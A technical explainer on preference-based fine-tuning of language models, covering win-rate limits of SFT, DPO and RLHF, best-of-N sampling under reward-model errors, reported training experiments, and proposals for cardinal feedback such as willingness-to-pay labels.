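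If the source of competing responses is poorly chosen, IPO can favor a response other than the best one. Suppose the steady response from an earlier section beats each of two competitors 75% of the time and the uneven response 60% of the time, while the uneven response beats one of those competitors 99% of the time. If the source nearly always supplies that competitor, IPO tilts more strongly toward the uneven response, even though the steady one beats every alternative. Chen and colleagues prove that no single source avoids this problem for all preferences. But whenever one response beats every other by a majority, there is a source with which IPO, starting from a uniform reference model, gives that response the highest probability.

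In online training, the model is the source of the pairs, so each round affects the next round's data. Chen and colleagues analyze the case where every round reaches its optimum exactly. In the cycle, with a fixed uniform reference model, all pairs from the current model, and beta below about 0.92, DPO keeps oscillating around the even mixture. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for beta. Mixing in pairs from a fixed source makes oscillation less likely.

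Developers sometimes also replace the reference model with the latest model after each round. Under Bradley-Terry, this repeats the tilt. In the running example with beta at 1, the win rate against the original anchor is 0.69 after the first round and 0.84 after the second. Further rounds approach a model that always gives response a. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against replacing the reference model, and Chen and colleagues call the outcome collapse. But always giving a also has the highest possible win rate, so an evaluator who objects must care about variety or about staying close to the original model. Replacing the reference model can also have practical advantages, since Lanchantin and colleagues found that keeping it fixed made response lengths more likely to collapse in their mathematics runs.

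Chen and colleagues tested the repeated updates on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. They simulated the updates directly, without training a language model, on 118 sets of four responses with cycles and 4,924 sets with a strongly consistent order. More aggressive updates led to larger oscillations in the sets with cycles and less variety in the consistent sets. The number of cycles is weak evidence of how common they are in people's actual preferences, because the researchers compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality. One response could beat another on helpfulness and lose to a third on brevity, which can create a cycle even if nobody's overall preferences contain one.

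## How much can fine-tuning on preferred responses raise win rate?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses is simpler than RLHF or DPO, but one round of it can't raise a model's win rate against its starting point above two-thirds, no matter how much data the developer has.

### Filtering, then imitation

SFT on preferred responses uses the labels to select the winner of each pair, then trains the model to minimize the average of −log p(winner | x). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this loss is lowest when the model gives each response to a prompt exactly as often as it appears among the winners for that prompt.

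Suppose both responses in each pair come independently from the starting model, p_ref. Fix a prompt, and let g(y) be the average preference probability of y against that model's responses. The first response is y and wins with probability p_ref(y) · g(y), and the same is true of the second. The share of winners that are y is therefore

```
p_SFT(y) = 2 · p_ref(y) · g(y)
```

SFT's target reweights the starting model by a factor of 2g(y), which is never more than 2. RLHF's target also reweights the starting model, but its factor is exponential and can be much larger when beta is small.

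In the running example, the average preference probabilities of a, b and c are 0.872, 0.500 and 0.407, so the factors are 1.74, 1 and 0.81. Multiplying the starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 by these factors gives about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33.

Theorem 5.1 in Zhang and Ranganath's paper gives this target's exact win rate against the starting model:

```
win rate = 0.5 + 2 · Var(g)
```

Here Var(g) is the variance of g(y) over the starting model's responses, averaged over prompts. The proof takes three steps for each prompt:

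1. The target's win rate is the average of g over its responses, or Σ 2 · p_ref(y) · g(y) · g(y). This is twice the starting model's average of g².
2. The average of g² equals the variance of g plus the square of its mean.
3. The mean of g is 0.5, because a model wins half the time against itself. The win rate is therefore 2 · (Var(g) + 0.25).

In the example, a is 0.372 above the mean, b is at the mean, and c is 0.093 below it. The variance is 0.1 × 0.372² + 0.4 × 0.093², or about 0.0173. The win rate is 0.535, far below the maximum of 0.872.

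### Why the maximum is out of reach

Zhang and Ranganath prove that SFT's win rate stays below 1 whenever the starting model has at least three possible responses. The formula also implies a tighter limit of 2/3. If we draw three responses from the starting model and label each of the three pairs, the average of g² is the chance that the first response beats both others. At most one of the three can beat both others, and each has the same chance of doing so, so this chance is at most 1/3. SFT's win rate is twice this chance, so it is at most 2/3.

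It falls short of 2/3 when the three labels sometimes form a cycle, which can happen just because labelers are inconsistent:

```
win rate = 2/3 · (1 − chance that the three labels form a cycle)
```

If every label is a coin toss, the chance of a cycle is 1/4 and SFT does not raise win rate. In the running example, the chance of a cycle is about 20%.

SFT therefore lacks win-rate consistency. Every response the starting model can give keeps some probability in SFT's target, because it at least ties with itself. The target has the highest possible win rate only if all the responses are equally good, in which case training was unnecessary. With RLHF, a developer can lower beta to approach the maximum, but SFT has no such setting.

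SFT also lacks win-rate correspondence, meaning that a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. A model that gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a win rate of 0.83, but its SFT loss is 2.49, compared with 1.05 for the starting model. The loss is high because b and c make up 83% of the preferred responses and this model seldom gives them. Training that moved this model back to the starting point would reduce the loss to 1.05 but lower the win rate by 33 percentage points.

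A developer can exceed the limit by repeating the procedure with new pairs from the latest model. In the example, the win rate against the original model would be 0.535 after one round, 0.586 after two, 0.658 after three and 0.813 after five. Each round requires new labels, and the model must match its target closely, which is easy with three responses but not with a real language model.

### Why varied responses help

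If a model's responses to a prompt are all about equally good, the variance of g is near zero and fine-tuning on the preferred ones raises win rate very little. Zhang and Ranganath therefore suggest collecting more varied responses for labelers to compare. The responses have to differ in how much people like them, so ten paraphrases of one answer would add almost nothing.

If the starting model in the example gave a, b and c equally often, the variance would be 0.039 instead of 0.017, and SFT's win rate against that starting model would be 0.579.

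But bad responses raise the variance just as good ones do. Suppose the starting model gives gibberish half the time, gibberish loses to everything else, and the other half of its responses are as before. SFT then has a win rate of 0.629 against the starting model, a gain of 0.129 compared with the original 0.035. But the trained model still produces gibberish a quarter of the time and wins only 38% of comparisons with the original reference model. So the advice makes sense when the extra variety includes responses better than the usual ones, and a large gain over the starting model isn't evidence that it does.

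### Stricter filters

A developer doesn't have to keep every winner. Let k(y) be the chance that a filter keeps response y, averaged over competitors and labels, and let K be the share of all responses that it keeps. Theorem 5.2 says that the win rate of a model trained to imitate the kept responses is

```
win rate = 0.5 + Cov(k, g) / K
```

again averaged over prompts. The covariance is large when the filter keeps well-liked responses much more often than others. Dividing by K means that a filter can also do well by keeping very little, as long as it discards mostly the worse responses. Throwing away half the winners at random doesn't help, because it halves both the covariance and K. For ordinary SFT on winners, k equals g and K is 0.5, so the formula reduces to Theorem 5.1.

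The table shows what three filters would do in the running example.

| What the filter keeps | Share of responses kept | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner of each pair | 50% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.535 |
| The winner, if three labelers all agree | 18% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.630 |
| Any response with a preference probability of at least 0.85 over its competitor | 9% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.872 |

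The last filter reaches the maximum, so SFT's weakness comes from the choice of filter, not from imitation itself. But this filter requires preference probabilities, which a developer would have to estimate with an imperfect judge or reward model.

### Best-of-N sampling

Another way to filter more strictly is to choose from more than two responses. Best-of-N sampling does this by returning the highest-scoring of N responses, which a developer can show to users directly or use as an example for SFT. When preferences form a strict ranking and the scores match it, choosing the winner of each pair is the same as best-of-N sampling with N = 2.

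Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that the win rate against the original model is then

```
N / (N + 1)
```

provided that the model has so many different responses that it almost never repeats one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an intuitive explanation. Draw N + 1 responses, give N of them to best-of-N and leave one for the opponent. The best of them all is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, so best-of-N has it with probability N/(N + 1). For N = 2 this is 2/3, the limit for SFT on winners. For N = 8 it is 8/9.

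Repeated responses lower the win rate because they produce ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound, and that if no response has a probability above δ, the win rate is at most δ(N − 1)/2 below that bound. The gap is negligible for a long essay, but not for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the model usually gives the same answer. As N grows, the gap approaches half the probability of the best response. With two equally likely responses, for instance, the win rate can't exceed 0.75.

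Inconsistent preferences lower the win rate further, since even the best response sometimes loses. In the running example, with a scoring rule that always ranks the responses correctly, best-of-N has a win rate of 0.556 for N = 2, 0.626 for N = 4 and 0.803 for N = 16, compared with 0.667, 0.800 and 0.941 from the formula.

Best-of-N also gets close to the highest win rate possible for its KL from the original model. Under Gui and colleagues' assumptions, the optimum is the tilted distribution from the section on RLHF, with plain win rate in the exponent. By their formulas, this optimum has a win rate of about 0.676 at best-of-2's KL, compared with 0.667 for best-of-2. At best-of-8's KL, the difference is only about 0.001.

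The drawback of best-of-N is that it has to generate N responses for every request. Gui and colleagues avoid this by training a model to imitate best-of-N, using both the best and the worst response from each batch, so the N responses are needed only during training.

### When the scores are wrong

So far we have assumed that the scoring rule ranks every response correctly. Real reward models misrank some responses, and these errors matter more as N grows, because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as common.

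Here is a simple case. People's preferences form a strict ranking, and the reward model agrees with it except on 1% of the original model's responses. These are the worst responses of all, but the reward model scores them above everything else. It still orders 98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-N returns one of the bad responses whenever the batch contains any:

| N | Win rate according to the reward model | True win rate |
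|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyze this tradeoff in general. Let ε be the reward model's pairwise error, which is the chance that it misorders two responses from the original model (a mistaken tie counts as half an error). They compare best-of-N with any other model a developer might wish to match. Up to a constant factor, its win rate falls short of that model's by at most

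```
N · ε · log(1/ε)  +  E(N / log(1/ε))
```

The first term is the damage from misjudged responses, and it grows with N. The second term shrinks as N grows. In it, E(M) is the amount of the other model's probability that exceeds M times the original model's probability for the same response. If the other model always gives response a and the original gives it 10% of the time, E(4) is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, and E(10) is zero.

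Sriraman and Block also prove that for any method that only draws responses from the original model and scores them, there are cases where the shortfall is at least about as large as the smallest value of M · ε + E(M) over all M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so no method of this kind has a much better worst-case guarantee. Earlier work had found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured average true reward. Rare responses with extreme rewards can change that average a lot but hardly affect win rate. The more favorable result therefore depends on accepting win rate as the measure.

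To stop win rate from falling as N grows, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the batch instead of the highest-scoring one. The bound on the shortfall then becomes E(M) + M · ε + 1/N, again up to a constant, so drawing more responses no longer weakens the guarantee. In the case above, choosing from the top tenth of a very large batch would give a true win rate of 0.86, better than best-of-N at any N. But the developer still has to choose M well, because the top hundredth would consist entirely of the bad responses.

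Their main results use the original model as the anchor. For another anchor, they assume that it gives no response more than L times as often as the original model does, and the first term of the best-of-N bound grows by a factor of L. This isn't very reassuring for benchmarks that use a much stronger model as the anchor, because such a model may often give responses that the original almost never would, which would make L enormous.

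The same rise and fall appears with real reward models. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* tests three language models on 1,319 math word problems, with 512 stored responses to each problem. The reward score of the selected response kept rising with N, but accuracy peaked and then fell. If a correct answer always beats an incorrect one and all other pairs are ties, each percentage point of accuracy gained over the original model adds half a point of win rate.

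Average accuracy on pairs isn't enough to predict where the peak will be. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces the outcome to the highest scores that correct and incorrect responses receive. If scores are normally distributed, for example, performance can eventually fall when the scores of incorrect responses vary widely, because a large batch is then likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score. The paper derives a warning sign of this decline that can be computed from the scores alone. Developers who also have some true outcomes can use a more cautious rule from the math study. For each N, they compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the original model, then choose the N with the highest bound, or keep N at 1 if no bound is above zero.

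## Do methods that maximize win rate directly win more often?

In theory, RLHF with a small beta should reach a higher win rate than SFT, and its objective tracks win rate more closely than DPO's loss does. But when Zhang and Ranganath trained real models, RLHF did much worse than they had predicted, and moving the objective closer to win rate didn't reliably raise the win rate.

### The experiment

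The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and two datasets. OpenAssistant contains people's rankings of several replies to the same message, and Anthropic's HH contains comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each dataset, Pythia was first fine-tuned on the recorded responses, and this fine-tuned model served as both the starting model and the anchor.

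They then replaced the human labelers with a judge model, trained separately for each dataset. The same judge relabeled the pairs and scored the trained models on 100 test prompts. Its preferences therefore count as the true ones in this experiment, which makes it possible to train on exact preference probabilities.

Besides SFT and DPO, they tested a family of objectives that all have the form h-win rate minus beta times KL. The family varies in three ways:

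- h is the identity, the logarithm or the logit;
- beta is 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001;
- the preference probabilities come from the judge itself, from a second judge trained on the first one's labels, or from a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on those labels.

This gives 36 settings per dataset, all trained with PPO. RLHF combines the logit and the reward model, and needs no competing response. In every other setting, training draws one response from the current model and one from the starting model, and the reward is h applied to the estimated preference probability.

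### Results

On OpenAssistant, SFT's win rate against the starting model matched the prediction, as did DPO's at higher values of beta. DPO fell short of the prediction at lower values, and RLHF fell well short overall. RLHF's best win rate was 66.7%, about the theoretical maximum for one round of SFT on the starting model's own pairs.

Here are RLHF and two objectives that used the exact judge, with win rates in percent:

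| Dataset | Objective | beta = 0.001 | beta = 0.01 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | RLHF | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| HH | Logit, exact judge | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| HH | Identity, exact judge | 65.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| OpenAssistant | RLHF | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| OpenAssistant | Logit, exact judge | 49.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| OpenAssistant | Identity, exact judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 52.3 |

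The exact judge had the lowest average win rate on both datasets, even though exact preferences should have worked at least as well as estimated ones. Averaged over every h and beta, it reached 51.7% on HH, compared with 57.8% for the second judge and 55.9% for the reward model. On OpenAssistant the averages were 55.6%, 58.2% and 59.3%, in the same order.

No choice of h won consistently either. On HH, the identity averaged 62.2%, the logit 57.0% and the logarithm 46.2%. On OpenAssistant, the logarithm came first with 59.7%, followed by the identity with 57.1% and the logit with 56.2%.

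Some of these differences are probably noise. With one win or loss on each of 100 prompts, a win rate of 65% would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. The published errors are mostly smaller, around 1 point on HH and up to 4 on OpenAssistant, but gaps of a few points between settings still mean little. Three of the HH settings also have exactly the same win rate (69.94) and error (0.99). Either the three runs ended in the same behavior or someone copied a number by mistake.

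### Was optimization the problem?

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that optimizing an objective well matters more than which of these objectives one chooses. They argue that RLHF has the best objective but is the hardest of the three methods to optimize, while SFT has the worst objective but is the easiest.

In the paper's experiments, runs with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate. A rank correlation test gave p = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵ for training loss, compared with 0.968 for the source of the preference estimates and 0.133 for beta. Tests comparing pairs of h gave p-values of at least 0.54.

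This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scale of the loss depends on h. If the loss is minus the objective, a model that wins every comparison with probability 0.5 and pays no penalty has a loss of −0.5 when h is the identity, 0 when it is the logit and 0.69 when it is the logarithm. On HH, the logarithm also had the lowest average win rate. Pooling the runs could therefore produce a correlation even if loss didn't predict win rate among runs with the same h. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge the difference in scale and find the overall trend surprising. Comparing runs with the same h and beta would be a cleaner test.

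Beta may still matter despite its high p-value, because a rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. As beta goes from 0.001 to 1, the average win rates are 54.6%, 55.0%, 58.5% and 52.5% on HH, and 58.5%, 57.5%, 61.1% and 53.7% on OpenAssistant. On both datasets 0.1 was the best value and 1 the worst, so there may well be a pattern that the test can't detect.

I think the best evidence for the paper's reading is one entry in the table, the 45.1% win rate on HH after training with the identity as h, the exact judge and a beta of 1. In this setting, the training objective is exactly the measured win rate minus the KL penalty. The starting model scores 0.5 on this objective, and the trained model scores at most 0.451. Training therefore lowered the objective it was supposed to raise, at least on the test prompts, and neither a bad reward model nor a bad choice of h can explain that.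 In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost to the starting model more often than not.

So optimization did fail in some runs, but "optimization difficulty" covers several problems, and some of them are easier to fix than others.

**Noisy rewards.** In the running example, response b has a logit reward of −2.2 against a, 0 against b, and 0.4 against c, and PPO receives one of these at random. RLHF's reward model always gives b the same reward, so replacing it with the exact judge makes the rewards more accurate but also noisier. Zhang and Ranganath increased the noise by sharpening the judge's probabilities with a temperature of 0.2, which multiplies every logit by five. The three rewards would become −11, 0 and 2.0. Under the identity, rewards can never differ by more than 1. This difference in noise would explain why the identity did much better than the logit when both used the exact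 judge (61.3% to 49.0% on HH, on average).

They tried three learning rates for PPO, using only OpenAssistant, and chose the highest. An even higher rate might have worked better, and the best rate probably differs between settings because h and beta change the size of the rewards. The learning rate can affect win rate as much as anything in the table. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of 5 to 10 points in win rate between the two learning rates tested in each experiment.

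Training the same model in the same way can give very different results depending on the random seed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports online DPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with three seeds per setting. In one setting, the average win rate was 0.737 with a standard deviation of 0.387, as would happen if two runs won 96% of the time and the third won 29%. Results varied far less in most of the other settings. Zhang and Ranganath themselves recommend training with multiple seeds.

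The sharpened judge also limits how far the results apply to human preferences. The judge was 68.8% accurate. Sharpening turns a preference probability of 0.6 into 0.88 and 0.7 into 0.99, so its labels are much more consistent than people's. This consistency raises the win rates that both SFT and RLHF could reach in theory, so the predicted gains would be smaller with human labels.

### Larger models

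In later experiments on larger models, RL doesn't fall behind in the same way. It often beats DPO trained on stored pairs, but it doesn't always beat SFT or online DPO. Many of these experiments replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which can also serve as the second step of RLHF. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

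Lanchantin and colleagues included GRPO in the comparison of offline and online DPO described earlier, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reward model. Tsai and colleagues also started from that Llama model but used different prompts and a different opponent. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH prompts with demonstrations by GPT-5.1. The opponents differ, so the win rates below can be compared only within a row.

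| Experiment | Starting model | SFT | DPO on stored pairs | RL | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | 27.3% | not tested | 53.2% | 75.2% | 83.1% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 31.7% | 33.7% | 37.0% | not tested | 29.9% |
| Wiliński and colleagues | 50% | 79.0% | 46.9% | 72.4% | not tested |

In the first row, RL scored 22 points higher than offline DPO but 8 points lower than online DPO. Whether RL outperforms online DPO depends on the test. When GPT-4o judged responses on Arena-Hard, GRPO, an RL method, scored 54.3% and online DPO scored 50.4%.

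Online DPO gained 56 points in one experiment and lost 2 in another, starting from the same model. Tsai and colleagues searched only two learning rates for it and draw no conclusion about the method from this result. These results illustrate how little a ranking of methods means when the implementations differ.

SFT did best in the third row. It could exceed the two-thirds limit because the demonstrations came from a much stronger model rather than the starting model. With 500 demonstrations instead of 4,000, SFT's win rate was only 57.9%.

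When Wiliński and colleagues applied RL after SFT, win rate fell from 79.0% to 73.8%. The reward was the average of one language model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, while another model judged the final responses. They then used the same two scores, along with response length and topic, to learn a reward that distinguishes the demonstrations from the model's own responses. RL with this reward raised win rate to 85.8%. So the problem here seems to have been the reward, not the difficulty of maximizing it.

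RL also looks better in comparisons of PPO with DPO than it did in the Pythia experiment. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO runs with 17 different reward models, all starting from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of benchmarks, and a DPO version averaged 60.3. With any reasonably good reward model, PPO came close to DPO, and the best PPO run beat it. These are benchmark scores rather than win rates, but they suggest that PPO can work reliably once tuned.

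The evidence on whether DPO models win more often than SFT models is mixed. In *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025), DPO models beat SFT models in about 92% of direct comparisons, for both a Qwen and a Llama model. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes teams that built their own training data and compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. On 100 prompts written by others, one team's SFT model won 11% of comparisons and its DPO model won 9%. In the rest, the models tied or both failed. Another team's SFT model won 22% and its DPO model won 40%.

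These results compare methods with one another, so they don't show whether the gap between theory and practice has closed. Zhang and Ranganath instead compared each method with the win rate its own target should have. RL could beat offline DPO by 22 points and still be far from its target's win rate.

### Using win rate as the reward

Some newer methods train on plain win rate instead of a reward model's raw score. The earliest evidence that this helps models win more often comes from Nash learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, reports that a model trained with Nash learning beat the same model trained with RLHF 59.8% of the time on summarization.

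Tsai and colleagues tested Direct Nash Optimization, which aims at the same equilibrium. In practice, it repeatedly samples responses, has GPT-4o rate them alongside one of its own, and trains on the pairs with the clearest winner using a DPO loss. Three rounds raised the Llama model's win rate from 31.7% to 45.3%, 8 points above offline DPO. But offline DPO trained on older responses, mostly from weaker models. In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's responses lowered the win rate by at least 6 points, so better data may explain much of the lead. GPT-4o, which rated the training responses, was also the judge and the opponent in the evaluation.

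A simpler approach is to compare the responses in a GRPO group with one another and reward each for the share of the others it beats. This is plain win rate with the current model as the anchor. *ArenaRL* (2026) applies it to agents with open-ended tasks, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies it to proposing research ideas. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16, so ArenaRL also uses tournaments that need fewer. On the Open-Travel benchmark, *ArenaFlow* (2026) reports 35.9% for ArenaRL and 16.4% for GRPO with separately scored responses. But ArenaRL also gives its judge the agent's reasoning, so the two methods differ in more than the form of the reward.

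*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a better-controlled test with an image generator. Training on raw reward scores made the images drift toward a dark style that the reward model overrated. The researchers then used the same reward model's scores only to decide which image in each pair won, and trained on the resulting win rates. The drift became much weaker.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 50. GRPO subtracts the average, 14, which leaves −13, −12, −11 and 36. The update then depends almost entirely on the last response, whose score may be a mistake, and it hardly distinguishes the other three. Their win rates within the group are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The last response still ranks highest, but one extreme score can no longer dominate the update.

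*GOPO* (2026) trains Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters using the ranks of responses instead of their raw rewards. This method reaches GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point, its win rate against GRPO's best model is only slightly above 50%. In this case, at least, using ranks made training faster but didn't make the final model much better.

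## What do comparisons leave out about how much people value a response?

Training on ranks discards the sizes of reward differences, but this is a loss only if the sizes measure something worth keeping. In RLHF, they come from how consistently people choose one response over another, and people can be very consistent about a choice that hardly matters to them.

Economists use the word utility for a number that measures how much someone values an outcome. Comparisons are ordinal feedback, because they show only which of two responses has the higher utility. Cardinal feedback also shows how much higher that utility is.

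### Consistency and importance

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, unlimited comparisons identify each response's reward up to an additive constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. In the running example, a's reward is 2.20 above b's, and b's is 0.41 above c's. The first difference is about 5.4 times the second, but this does not show that replacing b with a is worth about 5.4 times as much as replacing c with b.

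That conclusion assumes that the reward is the utility. Suppose instead that people choose each response in proportion to its utility, so that y beats y′ with probability u(y) / (u(y) + u(y′)). Utilities of 13.5, 1.5 and 1 for a, b and c then produce the same three preference probabilities, but replacing b with a is now worth 24 times as much as replacing c with b. Under this second rule, the reward is the logarithm of the utility, so both rules fit the Bradley-Terry model and no amount of comparison data could distinguish them.

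Choices may also be noisier on some prompts than on others. If τ(x) is the amount of noise on prompt x, we get

```
P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( [u(x, y) − u(x, y′)] / τ(x) )
```

and comparisons identify only the ratio inside the brackets. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two improvements. One removes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases. If the spelling fix is worth 0.2 with noise of 0.05, and the medical fix is worth 100 with noise of 25, both ratios are 4 and both responses win 98% of the time. A reward model would give the two improvements the same value. This is also why it was hard to defend using a single h for every prompt.

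### Trade-offs between prompts

Whether this matters depends on whether the developer has to choose between the two improvements. Whitfill and Slocum consider a single evaluator, such as the developer, who has preferences over whole models. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is a utility function u such that the evaluator always prefers the model with the higher total

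```
Σ over x, y of  p(y | x) · u(x, y)
```

Here u includes both how often a prompt occurs and how much it matters. Adding a constant to all the utilities on one prompt doesn't affect which model is best, because every model gets that constant. Multiplying those utilities by 10 can change which model is best, and ordinal data don't determine this scale.

Their theorem says that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always select the best available model. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

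1. Model 1 is better on the first prompt, and Model 2 is better on the second.
2. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1. Another cares more about the second and prefers Model 2.
3. The developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they produce identical labels.
4. The algorithm therefore selects the same model for both, and one of them gets the worse model.

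The paper gives an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on the first, which adds 100 units of utility compared with model B. Model B does better on the other two, by 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, so it has the higher h-win rate for every increasing h, but A's total utility is 99.6 units higher.

If the developer could combine A's medical answer with B's other two answers, comparisons would be enough to find the best model. The theorem therefore matters only when improving one response makes another worse. This probably happens often, since all of a model's responses depend on the same weights and a KL penalty limits how much they can change in total. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. DPO loss is an unreliable guide to quality, so those responses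 didn't necessarily get worse, but training gave up accuracy on some examples to gain it on others.

The theorem assumes labels without noise. A defender of RLHF could reply that real labels are noisy and that the noise provides the missing scale. That works if τ is the same on every prompt and the logistic rule applies to utility itself, but comparisons alone can't confirm either assumption.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

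Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If w is the amount for replacing y with y′, the reward model minimizes

```
( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²
```

and the rest of RLHF stays the same. They prove that with enough data this always finds the best available model, provided that the amounts equal the differences in utility. They also give a version of DPO with a squared loss, in which the model has to learn a gap ten times as wide for an improvement worth ten times as much.

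Five labelers rated how much better one response was than the other in more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that each pair took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one pair, one response explained common data structures and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The improvement was valued at 6.34. In another pair, both responses accurately explained the term "nuclear family", and the improvement was valued at 0.13.

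A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for held-out pairs with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than a model trained on ordinal labels. This is partly expected, since only the first model was trained to predict amounts. The two models' implied rewards may also be in different units. The best evidence that the amounts are meaningful comes from a smaller experiment, in which labelers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall.

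Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on the choices did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The amounts selected the preferred model in 44 of these and the choices in 16, counting any model tied for best as preferred. So the choices were usually good enough, but the amounts helped a lot when the methods disagreed. Since the same labelers supplied the amounts and the overall preferences, this experiment can't show whether amounts are comparable between people.

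Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each kind of label:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
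| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows fit the theory well. Using the amounts hardly changed how often the model gave the preferred response, but it shifted the model's successes toward the pairs labelers cared about more. An unweighted score would miss nearly all of this improvement. The reported Arena-Hard gain of almost 55% is less impressive than it sounds, because the better model still lost about 94% of the time.

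In a simulation where a reward model supplied the exact difference in reward between the responses in each pair, training on those differences produced an average reward about 50% higher than DPO did. That gain is probably closer to the most that cardinal labels could achieve than to what labels from people would achieve.

### Is money a good scale?

The method assumes that each additional dollar is worth the same to a labeler, so an improvement they would offer $5 for is worth five times as much to them as one they would offer $1 for. This is plausible for small amounts. But nobody can offer more money than they have, so the amounts may understate the value of avoiding the worst errors. The labeler also isn't the person an error would harm, such as a patient who takes the wrong dose of a drug.

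The labelers didn't actually pay, and people may name larger amounts when the money is hypothetical. If everyone doubled every amount, the best model would stay the same, because only relative amounts matter. But the wrong model could look best if labelers exaggerated more for some kinds of improvement than for others, for example because they wanted to look concerned about safety.

Comparing how much different people value a response is harder. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This stops wealthier labelers from having more influence, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care about the responses.

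They mention choices between lotteries as another way to collect cardinal feedback. In the three-prompt example, an evaluator should be indifferent between a guaranteed improvement worth 0.2 and a 0.2% chance of the medical improvement worth 100. Finding that point of indifference would show that the medical improvement is worth 500 times as much. These questions would still be comparisons, so some comparisons can capture the missing information. Standard preference data lack it because each record compares two definite responses to the same prompt.

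### Grades and ratings

Many datasets record roughly how strongly a person preferred one response, using grades such as "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that developers mostly use these grades in improvised ways, such as requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences. The paper instead models how people assign grades, and its methods predict held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time. But the grades don't show how many slight improvements add up to a large one.

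Numerical ratings can help too. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between two responses' ratings to the DPO loss:

```
loss = −log σ( beta · gap − (beta / beta₁) · rating difference )
```

Here "gap" is the difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios, as in ordinary DPO. The model now has to widen the gap more when the ratings are further apart. A smaller beta₁ gives the ratings more weight. A second method keeps the DPO loss and adds a squared penalty for deviating from the rating difference, so it also works when some pairs have no ratings.

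Ratings are especially useful for measuring large differences in reward. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of 5 gives a preference probability of 99.3%, and a difference of 7 gives 99.9%, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two apart. For methods that use only comparisons, the known bounds on how much data they need grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential growth.

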